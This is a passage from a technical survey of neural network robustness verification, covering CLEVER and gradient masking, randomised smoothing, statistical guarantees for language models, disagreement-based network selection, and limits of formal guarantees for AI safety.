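Splitting has a weaker theoretical basis than plain sampling. It is unbiased if the random steps produce perfect samples and the scores have a continuous distribution, but either condition can fail. M breaks the second condition because a quarter of its inputs score exactly 0.5, and the first level lands on this plateau. The spike covers only 0.4% of the plateau, so the cutoff for the top 10% is still 0.5 at the next round, and the level never rises again. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against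 using the method because it seemed to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

Marzari works on the related problem of measuring how much of an input set violates a property. Exact counting is hard, so he develops approximations with provable probabilistic guarantees.

### CLEVER: estimating a safe distance

If someone chooses the perturbation deliberately, the distance to the nearest counterexample matters more than the failure rate. A bound on the network's steepness gives a bound on this distance. A function has Lipschitz constant L on a region if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs there. Let g(x) be the score for the predicted class minus the score for another class. The answer can switch to that other class only when g falls to zero, so it cannot switch within a distance of

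min(g(x₀)/L, R),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of g within distance R of the input x₀. If the margin g(x₀) is 2 and L is 4, the safe distance is 0.5, provided that R is at least that large.

Computing L is the difficult part. *Proof by bounding the outputs* would give an upper limit, but this is often loose on large networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) gives an exact method using mixed-integer programming and proves that even approximating the constant is hard in general.

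Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate L from samples instead. On a smooth region, L is the largest size of the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to each input. Their score, CLEVER, comes from the following steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance R of the input, compute the size of the gradient of g at each, and keep the largest.
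2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Its cumulative distribution function is exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 from a upwards.
4. Use the fitted endpoint a as the estimate of L, and compute the distance.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the maxima of large samples, suitably rescaled, converge to a limiting distribution, it must belong to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint, as the gradients must have if L is finite. Fitting this distribution allows the estimate to exceed the largest gradient in the sample. Weng and colleagues tested the fit statistically and rejected it for very few images, though this doesn't prove that the estimated endpoint is correct.

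A true safe distance can never exceed the distance to a known adversarial example, so a CLEVER estimate that does is not a valid lower bound. This happened on 15% to 25% of images for the image classifier Inception-v3, depending on which wrong class the attack aimed for, and on at most 4% for two other large classifiers. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small.

### Masked gradients

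Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

where ceil rounds up to a whole number. With c = 255, this rounds each input to one of the levels that an 8-bit image uses anyway, so the network behaves almost as before. But the staircase is flat except at the jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

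CLEVER is only meant for Lipschitz continuous functions, and the staircase is not one. Goodfellow therefore replaces the jumps with steep ramps, which satisfy the condition. By narrowing the ramps, he can make the chance that any sample lands on one as small as he likes. Rounding in a computer can unintentionally have a similar effect. For example, an S-shaped activation function can become so flat that its gradient rounds to zero, and the user then gets a good score with no warning.

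Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. They compute gradients from the network's outputs before they are converted to probabilities, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients. If the network contains a staircase function h, they keep it when running the network but treat it as the identity function when computing gradients, since h(x) is close to x. On a 121-layer image classifier with randomly chosen target classes, the average CLEVER score was 0.356, compared with 0.262 after reducing the images to 3 bits per colour and 0.278 after JPEG compression, so masking the gradients didn't raise the score.

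They conclude that this remedies Goodfellow's concerns. It does answer the staircase example, but Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about a mask can remove it. His objection about unnoticed masks still stands, and a finite sample of gradients still yields no bound.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) later compared CLEVER's estimates of Lipschitz constants with guaranteed bounds, in a setting where nobody was trying to deceive CLEVER. The estimates were about 1% too low on average, which makes the safe distance slightly too large. On one network, however, CLEVER estimated a constant of about 127 at one point in training and less than 4 at all others. The guaranteed bounds showed that 127 was too high. An overestimate only makes the safe distance too small, but nobody could have detected this one from the estimate alone. ISO/IEC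 describe a technique of this kind in their draft standard on statistical methods and advise using it to compare networks, not as an absolute assessment.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues get a guarantee from sampling by replacing the classifier with a smoothed version. Let f be any classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to x + ε.

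Suppose f gives class A to the noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. If someone shifts x by a distance d, the noisy copies shift too, and the probability of class A may fall. Cohen and colleagues work out the worst case among all classifiers that agree with the known probability. It is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and for this classifier the probability of A after the shift is

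Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The result stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so g keeps returning A within that radius. With more than two classes, if every other class has probability at most q, the radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

For σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(q) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 2.326 ≈ 0.58. After a shift of 0.5, the probability of class A is at least 63%. R is the largest radius that anyone can guarantee from the class probabilities alone, because the worst-case classifier changes its answer just beyond it.

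Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it by sampling. If 299 noisy copies all receive class A, p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, and with 688 such copies the confidence rises to 99.9%. The program has to choose class A from a separate sample, so that the same chance results don't both select the class and raise its estimated probability. The confidence level is the chance that sampling produces a valid bound on p. If the bound is valid, the guarantee covers every shift within the radius, including those that an attacker would choose.

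Larger radii quickly become expensive. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 1.0 needs p to be at least 0.99997, which takes about 95,000 copies without a single exception. More noise also gives a larger radius, but it makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet:

| Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
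| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 in one pixel, or of 8 in each of 1,000 pixels. At the time, no other method had certified classifiers on full-size ImageNet photographs. Smoothing could do so because the theorem holds for any f, even one that is not a neural network.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to f. For example, suppose f reports whether M(x) is within the limit of 0.6. At x = 0.7 with σ = 0.25, M breaks the limit on only about 0.2% of noisy inputs, so with enough samples the certified radius approaches 0.71. Yet M breaks the limit at x = 0.702. The smoothed classifier is stable because it averages over the spike, which is still there in M. To benefit from the certificate, an engineer has to use g, which means running the network on many noisy copies of each input.

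### Three results for the same point

The three approaches give very different numbers for M at x = 0.7, although none of the numbers is wrong:

| Approach | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, with noise σ = 0.25 | The output exceeds 0.6 about 0.2% of the time | A rate for this noise only, with a confidence interval |
| CLEVER | No failure within about 0.0003 | An estimate with no guarantee |
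| Randomised smoothing, with σ = 0.25 | No change of answer within about 0.71 | Holds with stated confidence, but only for the smoothed version |

The CLEVER figure is the margin of 0.1 divided by the spike's slope of 300, or about 0.0003. This is a correct lower bound on the real distance, which is about 0.0013, because the spike is wide enough for the samples to hit it. If every sample missed the spike, CLEVER would find no slope near 0.7 and return the full search radius, which could be 0.2.

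The failure rate is probably the most useful of these results for a sensor with random noise, but it is the least useful against an attacker, who will look for the 0.2% of inputs that fail. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method and add that counterexamples may have probability zero under the chosen distribution, in which case no amount of sampling will find them. A proved safe distance guarantees a failure rate of zero within that distance, but a safe distance can't be inferred from a low failure rate.

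### Can statistical methods explore the entire input space?

The draft standard contrasts formal verification with statistical methods that estimate failure probabilities. According to ISO/IEC, these methods are not sound but "can explore the entire input space" and provide counterexamples.

The claim about the input space is false if taken literally, because any feasible sample covers a negligible share of the possible inputs, even for small images. In the draft's introduction, ISO/IEC describe the input space as hard to explore exhaustively and promise only a wide exploration. They also warn that, for agents that act over time, sampling can miss sequences that lead to a forbidden state.

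Sampling has the advantage that it can draw from the whole domain, whereas formal proofs often cover only small regions around individual inputs. An engineer can sample recorded street scenes without defining a street scene in pixels. But sampling does not necessarily reach every region it could, as the eight properties that ten billion samples missed show. Randomised smoothing covers every input within its radius, but through a theorem rather than by exploration.

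The ISO/IEC draft classifies the network as robust if the probability of a violation is below the chosen threshold. It would be safer to compare the threshold with the upper confidence limit than with the estimate. After 100 trials without a failure, the estimate is zero, which passes any threshold, but the failure rate could still be 3%.

### Statistical guarantees for language models

The same statistics apply to large language models, because the number of trials needed doesn't depend on the number of parameters. *Lumos* (2025) describes specifications such as "a response is safe with probability at least 0.99 for prompts from a stated distribution". The tester draws independent prompts, counts the safe responses and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval. With a two-sided 95% interval, 368 safe responses in a row are enough to meet this specification. The result applies only to that distribution,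 and users' prompts may be quite different.

Nazeri and colleagues study a single fixed prompt, where the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. They treat the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. A search follows the branches that look most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. Unexplored branches can only add to this sum, so it is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm even if the search misses many harmful responses.

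In one test on a model with 3 billion parameters, sampling gave an interval from 0 to 0.052 for the probability, while the search proved it was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Each method had a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for roughly 70 sampled responses, so sampling had little chance of finding such a rare event. Some of the proved lower limits were far too small to matter in practice, the lowest being about 10⁻³⁴. A lower limit can show that a model is unsafe but not that harm is rare, so Nazeri and colleagues still have to rely on the upper limit from sampling for evidence of safety.

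Guarantees against changes to the prompt are harder to get. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports that unmodified models can be certified on some tasks but only to a limited extent. Correcting the bias that the perturbations introduce raised the share of certified examples, although the guarantees remained conservative. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives a probabilistic certificate for a defence that randomly alters characters in the prompt, but the certificate depends on an assumption whose error rate must be estimated from data.

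Another option is to let the model decline to answer and to limit the error rate among the answers it gives. Conformal methods do something similar by using labelled examples to set a threshold. In *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) describe a system that compares the model's probabilities with those of a simpler baseline and answers only when the difference provides enough evidence. Across eight datasets, the system answered 77.0% of questions at an error rate of 2%. In high-stakes tests, it blocked 96% of critical errors, compared with 18% to 31% for entropy-based methods. However, the certificate covers only how often errors occur, not how serious they are.

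## Proving limits on disagreement between networks

A verifier can prove limits on how much two networks disagree, which sampling cannot do. It treats the two networks as one and searches a whole input domain for the largest difference between their outputs. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), Amir, Maayan and colleagues use these limits to choose among networks that all did well under training conditions. In 2024 Amir and colleagues published a longer version with another benchmark and more comparisons.

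The method relies on the Karenina hypothesis, named after the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and unhappy ones differ. Similarly, right answers should resemble each other, while there are many ways to get an answer wrong. Under this hypothesis, if networks that started from different random weights give similar outputs for every input in a domain, they probably work well there, even on out-of-distribution inputs.

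If each input has a single right answer and two networks are always within 0.1 of it, their outputs never differ by more than 0.2. By the same reasoning, if a verifier finds an input where they differ by 0.5, at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more at that input. Agreement doesn't show that the networks are right, because both can make the same mistake.

### Thresholds and scores

Let Ψ be the input domain and d a measure of the distance between two outputs, such as the absolute difference. The pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT) of two networks is the largest distance between their outputs anywhere in the domain:

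PDT(N₁, N₂) = the smallest α for which d(N₁(x), N₂(x)) ≤ α for every x in Ψ.

The disagreement score of a network is its average threshold with the other networks in a set of k:

DS(Nᵢ) = (1/(k − 1)) · Σ PDT(Nᵢ, Nⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

The score averages over networks, but each threshold is a worst case over inputs, so a single input with a large difference is enough to raise that threshold.

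To compute a threshold, Amir and colleagues run a binary search:

1. Join the two networks into one that feeds the same input to both and returns both outputs. It is about twice the size of either.
2. Set a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit that the difference cannot exceed. The user supplies the upper limit from knowledge of the task.
3. Ask the verifier whether any input in the domain makes the outputs differ by at least α, the midpoint between the limits.
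4. If the answer is SAT, raise the lower limit to α. If it is UNSAT, reduce the upper limit to α.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the gap between the limits is small enough.

The network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) and the simpler network R(x) = ReLU(x) agree exactly for every x up to 0.5, so no training data from that range could distinguish them. Above 0.5, N stays flat while R keeps rising, so they differ by x − 0.5. Over the domain from −1 to 1, their threshold is therefore 0.5, reached at x = 1. If the search starts with an upper limit of 1, the first query tests for a difference of at least 0.5 and returns x = 1. The next queries, at 0.75, 0.625 and so on, are all UNSAT. Ten queries narrow the threshold to between 0.5 and 0.501.

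M, the network with the spike, gave the same results as N on all 201 tests, but their threshold is 0.3 because the verifier finds the top of the spike at x = 0.702. The threshold for M and R is 0.5, again at x = 1. With M included, the disagreement scores are therefore 0.4 for both N and M, and 0.5 for R.

### Removing the networks that disagree most

The selection procedure starts with several networks that differ only in the random seed used for training. Amir and colleagues first discard any that do badly under training conditions. They compute the threshold for every pair (120 pairs for 16 networks) and then remove the 25% of networks with the highest disagreement scores. They recompute the scores among the remaining networks and repeat the removal until the scores are nearly equal or a set number of rounds has passed. The verifier only has to run once for each pair, because removing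 a network doesn't change the thresholds between the others.

They also tried two other removal rules. The largest-gap rule sorts the scores, finds the biggest jump between neighbouring scores and removes every network above it. The combined rule applies either the earlier rule or the largest-gap rule in each round, whichever removes more networks.

In the example, the procedure would remove R first, which is right if the output must stay below 0.6. But if the task is to return x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, R is the only correct network of the three, and the procedure keeps two networks that share a fault.

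### The four experiments

Three of the benchmarks use deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to control something by trial and error, with rewards for good results. The fourth uses ordinary training on labelled examples. For each benchmark, Amir and colleagues chose a domain outside the training conditions, ran the selection with Marabou as the verifier, and then tested every network on inputs from the new domain to see which ones worked.

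| Benchmark | ReLUs per network | Networks | Poor in the new domain | Kept | Good ones removed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 48 | 16 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 48,000 |
| Mountain Car | 80 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10,080 |
| Aurora | 48 | 16 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 24,000 |
| Arithmetic | 30 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2,295 |

None of the networks that the procedure kept were poor.

In **Cartpole**, a network balances a pole on a moving cart. Its inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and its output is the cart's acceleration. During training, the platform ran from −2.4 to 2.4. The new domain covered positions from 2.4 to 10 on either side. On 20,000 test runs, only five of the 16 networks earned high rewards, including the three that remained after seven rounds. Every query finished within 12 hours.

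In **Mountain Car**, a car has to climb out of a valley and reach a flag. In the new domain, the flag was higher up, and the car started further to the right, moving fast in the wrong direction. Twelve networks still reached the flag and four failed. Each removal rule kept three networks, and the reported five match the networks kept by at least one rule. Every query finished within an hour.

Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its 30 inputs are three statistics about the connection from each of the last ten time steps. In training it started sending at 0.3 to 1.5 times the capacity of the link. In the new domain it started at two to eight times the capacity, on a link that could store few waiting packets. Performance in training poorly predicted performance in the new domain. For example, network 4 scored lower than networks 2 and 5 in training but did better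 than both in the new domain. The first four networks the procedure removed were the four worst. All but 12 queries finished within 12 hours.

Amir and colleagues repeated the Aurora tests with different probability distributions over the same domain and again found that the selection avoided the poor networks. They expected this, because a threshold covers every input in the domain regardless of how often each one occurs. They also trained a second set of 16 networks with longer episodes. Five of these were poor, and each of the three removal rules eliminated all five.

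In the arithmetic task, each network received ten numbers and had to return the sum of the first two. The training numbers lay between −10 and 10, and the new domain ran from −1,000 to 1,000. Amir and colleagues trained 50 networks but used only the five that performed best and the five that performed worst in the new domain. This left out the intermediate networks, which would have been hardest to sort. More than 96% of the queries took less than an hour, and the longest took almost 14 hours.

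The arithmetic benchmark used 51 queries for each pair of networks at a precision of 20, which is more than a binary search needs. The queries may have tested fixed values instead, since checking every multiple of 20 from 0 to 1,000 would take 51 queries.

The selections are unlikely to be luck. Three networks chosen at random would all be good less than 2% of the time for Cartpole, about 6% for Aurora and 8% for arithmetic. Mountain Car is weaker evidence because the figure there is 39%.

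Amir and colleagues therefore reran Mountain Car with fewer good networks in the pool. They combined the four poor networks with every possible group of four good ones, which gave 495 pools. At least one poor network survived selection in 372 of these pools under the 25% rule and in 120 under the largest-gap rule. A network picked at random from the survivors was still more likely to be good, 74% of the time under the 25% rule and 87% under the largest-gap rule, compared with 50% before selection. But whether selection removes every poor network depends on the pool and the rule.

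A more direct test of the hypothesis compared thresholds among the networks that the procedure removed. Pairs of good networks had lower average thresholds than pairs of poor ones on every benchmark, by between 21% and 63%. But good networks could still disagree a lot. On the arithmetic task, their average threshold was 180, compared with 299 for the poor ones, even though each input has only one right answer. The scores can rank networks, but they don't give a level of disagreement below which a network is good.

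### The distance measure for Cartpole and Mountain Car

For Aurora and the arithmetic task, the distance is the absolute difference between the two networks' outputs. For the other two benchmarks, Amir and colleagues took the largest difference over inputs where both outputs are zero or positive, did the same for inputs where both are zero or negative, and used the smaller result.

They chose this measure because good and bad networks may differ in the direction of their actions, for example when a cart is at the edge of the platform. But their definition excludes every input where one network pushes left and the other pushes right. Suppose one network outputs x and another outputs −x, for x between −1 and 1. These networks push in opposite directions at every input except x = 0, where both outputs are zero, so their threshold is 0. A low threshold on these two benchmarks therefore doesn't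 establish that two networks make similar decisions everywhere in the domain.

### Cheaper substitutes for the verifier

Many hours of solver time are only worthwhile if faster methods select worse networks. Amir and colleagues tested three substitutes in the 2024 paper.

Gradient search starts at one input and moves in the direction that increases the difference between the two outputs. It can stop at a local maximum, so it may underestimate the threshold. On the first set of Aurora networks, a single-step search found the same value as the verifier for 70 of the 120 pairs, and a many-step search did so for 104. With either search, the 25% rule and the combined rule still removed every poor network, but the largest-gap rule kept one poor network. On the second set, the single-step search was good enough for all three rules.

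Gradient search did much worse on Cartpole and Mountain Car, where the distance measure also restricts the outputs. It matched the verifier on 56 and 38 of the 120 pairs, respectively, and every removal rule kept at least one poor network. The searches, as described, start from the midpoint of the domain, so running them from many random points might have brought their results closer to the verifier's.

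In another test, Amir and colleagues estimated each threshold from 1,000 random inputs. Poor networks survived under some removal rules on Mountain Car and the first Aurora set, but none survived on the other three sets of networks. This is a strong result for such a small sample. A computer can run networks of this size on many millions of inputs in the time one hard query takes, so the comparison doesn't show how well sampling would do with equal computing time.

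The last substitute was ensemble variance. Amir and colleagues formed all 560 groups of three from the 16 Cartpole networks and measured how much the outputs in each group varied on 10,000 random inputs. The group with the lowest variance included a poor network. This measure averages variance over inputs, so it can miss a large disagreement in a small part of the domain. They report this test on only one benchmark and compare only a single group with the verifier's choice.

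The experiments give stronger evidence for using disagreement to select networks than for using a verifier to measure that disagreement. The verifier's advantage was clearest on the two benchmarks with the unusual distance measure.

### What the selection cannot guarantee

The 2023 paper describes its aim as "general generalizability guarantees" for an entire domain. In the 2024 paper, Amir and colleagues state that the method cannot guarantee that the selected networks are correct or generalise. The verifier proves how far the networks' outputs can differ, but it is still a hypothesis that networks which agree will perform well.

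They also acknowledge that the method assumes a single solution to the task. Two drivers can both avoid an obstacle by passing it on opposite sides, but two networks that learned these strategies would have a high threshold. This could be one reason the procedure removed good networks on every benchmark. Losing them matters little to an engineer who needs only one working network, but it shows that a high score doesn't prove a network is bad.

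The choice of domain may also have excluded some good networks. The engineer has to supply a range for every input, and for Aurora this requires someone who can translate levels of congestion into numbers. The ranges form a box, which can contain combinations of position and speed that never occur in practice. A disagreement at an impossible input raises the score just as much as one at a common input. If the inputs come from another network, as they often do in larger systems, there may be no obvious range.

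The more serious risk is a flaw that all the networks share. In these experiments the networks had the same architecture, training data and training method, so a gap in the data could mislead all of them in the same way. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a way to make this less likely by training networks to fit the same labelled data while encouraging them to disagree on out-of-distribution examples. If such training can find very different networks that fit the data equally well, agreement between ordinary networks may partly reflect their similar training. The same concern applies to using average disagreement to estimate test error.

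### Choosing an ensemble whose members fail separately

The same group had earlier used a verifier for nearly the opposite purpose. An ensemble can correct the mistakes of individual members only if the members rarely fail together, so in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) look for members that do not share errors.

They start from agreement points, which are inputs that every network classifies in the same way, and use only those where the shared answer is correct. Around each point they allow every pixel to change by up to ε. Two networks have a mutual error there if some permitted change makes both of them wrong at once. The mutual error score ME is the share of agreement points where this happens, and a network's uniqueness score is

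US(Nᵢ) = 1 − the average of ME(Nᵢ, Nⱼ) over the other members j.

A network with a low uniqueness score tends to fail together with the others. The procedure replaces it with a spare network that has a higher score, and repeats this until no replacement helps.

Amir and colleagues trained ten small classifiers of handwritten digits, each with 30 ReLUs, and divided them into two ensembles of five. They used 200 agreement points, all images of a zero, and six values of ε. In one ensemble, replacing either of the two least unique members with a better candidate made the ensemble robust around more of the 200 random test images, which included other digits. Putting a less unique network into the other ensemble made it robust around fewer. Ordinary accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in both cases. Experiments on pictures of clothing gave similar results.

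Working with pairs of networks made the computation feasible. When the verifier received all five digit classifiers at once, 35% of the queries were still unfinished after 24 hours. Only about 1% of the queries about pairs timed out.

Here the verifier found far more mutual errors than gradient search. Across both datasets, it found them in 49,978 of 108,000 queries, while the best of three gradient methods found them in 27,703. On the digits alone, the verifier found three times as many as gradient search.

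These numbers show that separately trained networks are often vulnerable around the same images, but they don't contradict the Karenina hypothesis. In a mutual error, both networks are wrong, but their answers can differ. In one example, the same altered image of a nine made one network answer "2" and the other "7", so comparing their outputs would have exposed the error. The study doesn't report how often both networks gave the same wrong answer, which would defeat selection by agreement.

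### Faster ways to compute thresholds

As of 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the four selection experiments or tried them on larger networks. Related work has mostly made the underlying queries faster.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, modified Marabou to save impossible combinations of ReLU states and reuse them in later queries. A combination that is impossible under one query is also impossible under any stricter query about the same network. Reusing these combinations made three other verification tasks up to 1.9 times faster. Elsaleh and colleagues did not test disagreement thresholds, but some queries in the binary search are stricter versions of earlier ones. Any input that makes two networks differ by at least 0.75 also makes them differ by at least 0.5, so the query at 0.75 could reuse the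 combinations ruled out at 0.5. The next query, at 0.625, could also reuse those combinations, but not the ones ruled out at 0.75.

Another approach computes bounds on the difference between the networks' outputs. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, study ε-equivalence, which requires the outputs of two networks to differ by less than ε at every input in a set. Proving ε-equivalence is the same as proving a limit on the disagreement threshold. In the worst case this is as hard as ordinary verification, but a verifier can often save time by tracking how much the two networks differ at each layer.

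Bounding two networks' outputs separately can overstate how much they differ. If N is compared with an exact copy of itself, interval bounds place each output between −0.5 and 1, which allows a difference of up to 1.5. Tracking the difference directly gives zero at every layer, because both networks have the same input and weights. Teuber and colleagues represent the differences with zonotopes, shapes that record how several values depend on the same underlying variables. For ε-equivalence, their tool was typically more than ten times as fast as the alternative in eight of nine comparisons. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies the technique to global robustness.

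The benefit depends on the two networks having similar weights, as they do when an engineer removes some connections from a network and checks that it still behaves as before. Separately trained networks usually don't have similar weights. Even if they compute the same function, their hidden units may be in a different order. If the two ReLUs in the copy of N swap places, its outputs stay the same, but the first units of the two networks differ by up to 0.5. Teuber and colleagues also found that tracking differences doesn't help to prove that two classifiers always choose the same class. Faster tools for checking a modified network may therefore be of little use in the selection method, which compares networks that started from different random weights.

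## Whether a proved property shows that a network generalises

A proof about a single network, like a proved limit on disagreement, is not by itself a proof of good performance.

Suppose a verifier proves that a classifier gives the label "7" to every image that differs from one test image by at most 0.1 at each pixel. As with any stability proof, the label is right for all these images only if they all really show a 7.

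Another person's 7 has strokes in slightly different places, which turns some pixels from white to black. The image therefore almost always lies outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover it. For images with 784 pixels, the box fills at most 0.2^784 of the input space, or about 10^−548. This fraction exaggerates the problem because most of the space is meaningless noise, but the space is still too large to cover one box at a time.

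### From single proofs to a population

Engineers get a broader claim by drawing test images at random and measuring the share that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. This share is the certified accuracy. If 900 of 1,000 images pass, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 88% to 92%. The remaining 100 may include images on which the verifier ran out of time, so the share of truly robust images could be higher.

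Each of the 900 proofs is certain if the verifier is sound. Generalising from the 1,000 images to the population is an ordinary statistical inference, and it holds only for the distribution the engineers sampled. If they drew the images from one hospital's scanner, the interval does not apply to another hospital.

Plain accuracy on the same 1,000 images already estimates how well the network generalises to that distribution. Certified accuracy adds a guarantee for some changed distributions. If no pixel changes by more than 0.1 and the right answers stay the same, accuracy on the changed images is at least the certified accuracy. This covers mild sensor noise and small attacks, but not a new camera that makes every picture brighter by 0.2.

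### Would an expert call the counterexample an error?

A small change to an input can change its correct label. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, examined counterexamples from the verifier α,β-CROWN. In one, the network labels a slightly altered 0 as a "6", and the image does look like a 6. They call such a counterexample a false positive because an expert might accept either label.

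They tested three classifiers of handwritten digits and three of small colour photographs, using 1,000 images from each dataset. They let pixels change by up to 0.03, and also tested the digits with a limit of 0.05. People could not judge thousands of counterexamples, so a panel of other networks replaced the expert, with nine members for the digits and 13 for the photographs. A label was acceptable if about 30% of the panel chose it.

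By this standard, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples for digits (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 for photographs (3.4%) were false positives. Afzal and colleagues report 6.9% and 1.95%, but these figures match only the results for the first network in each group, with changes of up to 0.03.

They also checked the panel's decisions for those two networks by eye and found mistakes in both directions. By their corrected counts, 79 of the 695 digit counterexamples were false positives, which is 11.4%, although they state 12.86%. About nine in ten were therefore real errors. The corrected false positive rate for the photographs was 5.7%.

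In a last test on the first digit network, the verifier accepted any label the panel had given the original image. False positives fell to 3.2%, but the number of images proved robust rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the usual property can be too conservative, although correcting it made little difference on this network.

The same ambiguity affects successful proofs, which they did not examine. If the box around a 0 contains images that look like a 6, a proof of robustness guarantees that the network also classifies those images as 0.

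### What different specifications capture

Pixel distance is the simplest specification. Others describe realistic changes better or cover a whole domain, but they require more knowledge.

| Specification | Example | What it captures | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | No pixel changes by more than 0.03 | Noise and small attacks | Anyone who can choose a distance |
| Rotation or lighting | A scan becomes up to 20% brighter | Changes with a known formula | An engineer who knows the camera |
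| Monotonicity | Higher income never lowers a credit score, other things being equal | The direction of an effect | An expert in the field |
| Physical rule | A predicted stopping distance is never shorter than the brakes allow | Impossible or unsafe outputs | An engineer, if the inputs are physical quantities |
| Generative model | All images of pedestrians in fog that a trained generator can produce | Variation without a formula | A developer with enough data to train the generator |

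A lighting specification might add the same number b to every pixel, with b between 0 and 0.2. The permitted images form a line, whereas a pixel-distance specification of 0.2 lets every pixel change independently. The line is a much smaller set, so a proof may succeed for it even when the larger set contains counterexamples. ISO/IEC give the example of medical scans, which vary with the patient's position, the light in the room, reflections and noise. They call specifications for such conditions proxies. Someone still has to judge whether adding b to every pixel fairly describes a brighter room.

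Monotonicity can be checked without a list of right answers. For the small network N, it would require N(x) ≤ N(x′) whenever x ≤ x′. N satisfies this because its output rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays flat, but M doesn't, because its output drops from 0.8 to 0.5 on the far side of the spike. A verifier could find this fault even if nobody had chosen the limit of 0.6. But a network that always returns the same number is also monotone, so the property doesn't establish accuracy.

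Physical rules, like those for ACAS Xu, usually rule out certain errors and leave the exact answer open.

A generative model is a network G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. The specification requires N(G(z)) to be "pedestrian" for every z in a stated box, and a verifier can treat G and N as one larger network. Such a specification can cover changes in fog or handwriting that nobody can express as a formula. But the proof applies only to images that G can produce. If real fog looks different, N may fail in it, so the developer has to show that G generalises.

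### Guaranteed safe AI

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale when the property concerns events outside the computer. An engineer may want a guarantee that nobody gets hurt, but injuries are not among the network's outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, either with a full proof or with a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation.

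They grade each component by rigour. World models range from an opaque trained simulator to one proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for a person to read, and only the top three of their eleven levels give strong guarantees.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest specifying safety for a whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For example, an engineer can define a collision even though nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. But a proof that a car avoids collisions needs a world model that includes how often the camera network misses a pedestrian. Any estimate of that rate is again a claim about generalisation, and it has to come from data.

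Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs cannot establish what will happen in the physical world, because mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and any model of the world is a rough approximation. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its landing software for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

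Dickson also thinks that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation would also be missing, since a Google project that took several years mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

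Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, raises a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that developers who use a world model have only moved the problem, because they must now show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

### How far the replies succeed

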